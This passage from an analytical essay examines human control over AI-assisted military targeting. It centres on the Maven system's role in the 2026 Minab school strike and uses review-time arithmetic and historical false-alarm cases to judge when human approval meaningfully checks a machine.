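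If the officers described their work accurately, they were in the loop but did not have meaningful human control, and their approval did little to correct the machine.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports in one program. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), it can suggest and rank targets and recommend weapons, and it cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that Maven also ran Anthropic's language model Claude during the Iran war.

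The war began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor writes that American and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, puts the number of US strikes at 13,500 and reports that Maven supported almost all of them.

On the first day, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. A preliminary US military investigation found that the attack was a targeting mistake, according to The New York Times (2026). Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

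The school had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that satellite images from 2013 showed one compound, while images from 2016 showed a fence and a separate entrance for the school. Another surveillance tool had detected the change, but its findings never reached the targeting database.

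Albergotti argued in March that people, not AI, were to blame for the strike. Former officers told him that the base was probably on a list people had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. On this view, AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because a web search could have found the school and software that compared old and new images could have detected the fence. But the software would have helped only if somebody had set it up to make the comparison, and Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested one.

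In July CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in military databases that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", because they were in a hurry to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If so, this was the reverse of automation bias, since people overrode the software's warnings to save time.

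Other accounts still assign part of the blame to AI. O'Connor notes that several news organisations, citing US officials, attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school. These explanations are compatible, since people had left an old error in the database and a system that prepared strikes quickly gave them less opportunity to find it. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 26 November, and until it does, outsiders can't tell how much each cause mattered.

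Commanders had the final say in any case, but that did not protect the school. Their time pressure also differed from that of a crew facing a missile, because the United States and Israel chose when to begin the war and created much of that pressure themselves.

The US military has been slow to learn from the strike, at least in public. Analysts normally do a detailed third stage of damage assessment after a notable strike. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered one for Minab, and Central Command had restricted access to the investigators' interviews. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides.

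By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Officers also use more public information and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself. The new flags will help only if commanders act on them, and commanders reportedly failed to act on the old ones.

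It is also unclear whether Maven makes strikes safer overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at early uses of Maven in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the military introduced the system, and it found no evidence that the system reduced harm. The rise does not prove that Maven caused it, because commanders may also have changed whom they attacked and how often.

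### How long it takes to check 1,000 targets

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted targeting, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Some simple arithmetic shows when that is likely. The calculation takes 1,000 targets, roughly the first day's total in Iran, and compares the 20 seconds from the Lavender reporting with an assumed 30 minutes:

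- 1,000 × 20 seconds = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 person-hours
- 1,000 × 30 minutes = 30,000 minutes, or 500 person-hours

One officer could finish the shorter review in one shift. The longer one would take 63 people working eight hours each, or 32 people over two days, which is a small number for the US military. Some targets, such as a building in a crowded town, need far more than half an hour. If each target took four hours, the review would take 4,000 person-hours, or 250 people working eight-hour shifts for two days.

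Targeting specialists might be harder to find than to pay. Jack Shanahan, who ran Project Maven in its early years, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism. According to The Decoder, he could barely find people to fill such jobs as early as 2017. Shanahan still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

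The extra hours could be worthwhile. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 targets are mistakes, that a 20-second look catches five of them, and that a 30-minute review catches 45. The longer review would prevent 40 more mistaken strikes for about 494 extra hours of work, or roughly 12 hours for each one. These rates are invented, but the longer review would have to prevent far fewer mistaken strikes before the extra time seemed too much to spend to avoid bombing a school.

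More time helps reviewers only if they have new information to consider. Albergotti points out that people who saw only the outdated information about Minab had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Current images, a search for nearby schools or a warning that the file was ten years old would have given them a reason to stop.

Hill and Gerras's argument that human approval becomes a bottleneck is convincing for a mobile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but weak for a building. Officers can review fixed targets months before a war and check them again just before the attack, so striking 1,000 of them in a day does not require anyone to approve them at that speed.

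### Harm to civilians and escalation between states

Lavender and Minab are mainly evidence about the quality of human review. Israel was already at war in Gaza when its officers used Lavender, and the United States had just decided to attack Iran when it hit the school, so a mistaken target did not turn a crisis into a war in either case. Careful review might have saved many lives without making escalation between states any less likely.

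Still, the two kinds of harm can be connected. Summers points out that a lawful strike can anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, or divide the attacker's own allies. In British targeting practice, one adviser asks whether the armed forces could lawfully strike and another asks whether they should. Confirming with software that a building is a military target does not settle whether to strike it, and an officer with 20 seconds has no time to consider that question.

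No public evidence shows that the Minab strike itself caused Iran to widen the war. Iran had other reasons to fight on, since the first day's attacks also killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The planned boarding of the Chinese ship is more relevant to escalation, even though nobody was hurt, because it would have brought in a nuclear power that was not fighting.

### Time and contrary evidence

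A comparison of the individual incidents suggests that having more time was not enough.

| Case | Time to decide | Evidence against the first reading | Did it stop the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | A few minutes | Other sensors detected nothing | Yes |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | About 7 minutes | The ship's own altitude readings | No |
| British Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Hardly any that the crew could see | No |
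| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Not public | A friendly marker that another officer saw | No |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Not public, probably hours or more | The intelligence behind the report | Yes, just before the boarding |
| Minab, 2026 | 24 to 48 hours for the last review | Newer images and warnings about old data | No |

Petrov reached the right answer in minutes, while the officers who planned the Minab strike had at least a day and missed or ignored the evidence. In both successes, someone looked at information beyond the machine's conclusion and had the authority to act on it. Two successes are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the laboratory finding that advice is safest when people can check it.

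The Tornado case shows the limits of this remedy. The crew had a minute to decide and no link to the wider air picture, so even sceptical operators would have had trouble finding a reason to hold fire. Improving their communications before the battle would probably have helped them more than better judgment.

### Cases that stay secret

These cases are not a sound basis for estimating how often human control works, because they are a selected sample. Mistakes that kill people are hard to hide, while an officer who rejects a false alarm may not file a report. The incident with the Chinese ship became public only because four people spoke to CNN.

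Suppose officers face 100 false alarms and reject 95 of them. The five they accept cause deaths and make the news, while only one of the 95 rejections leaks out. A historian would know of six cases, including five in which human control failed, although the officers were right 95 per cent of the time.

The selection works in the opposite direction for nuclear alarms. If a leader had launched missiles because of a false warning, the war that followed might have left nobody to write about it, so every known case ended well. That record is therefore weaker evidence of good human judgement than it looks. If there had been ten serious false alarms and people had a three in four chance of rejecting each one, they would still have rejected all ten about 6 per cent of the time.

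No war is publicly known to have begun because two sides' AI systems reacted to each other. Similar reactions have occurred on a small scale between a machine and a person on the same side, when an F-16 fired on a Patriot radar, and on a much larger scale in finance, during the 2010 flash crash. The lack of a known military example between rivals is only weak reassurance, because rival countries have had few crises in which both sides relied on fast autonomous systems, and governments would have good reasons to keep quiet about any encounter that nearly went wrong.
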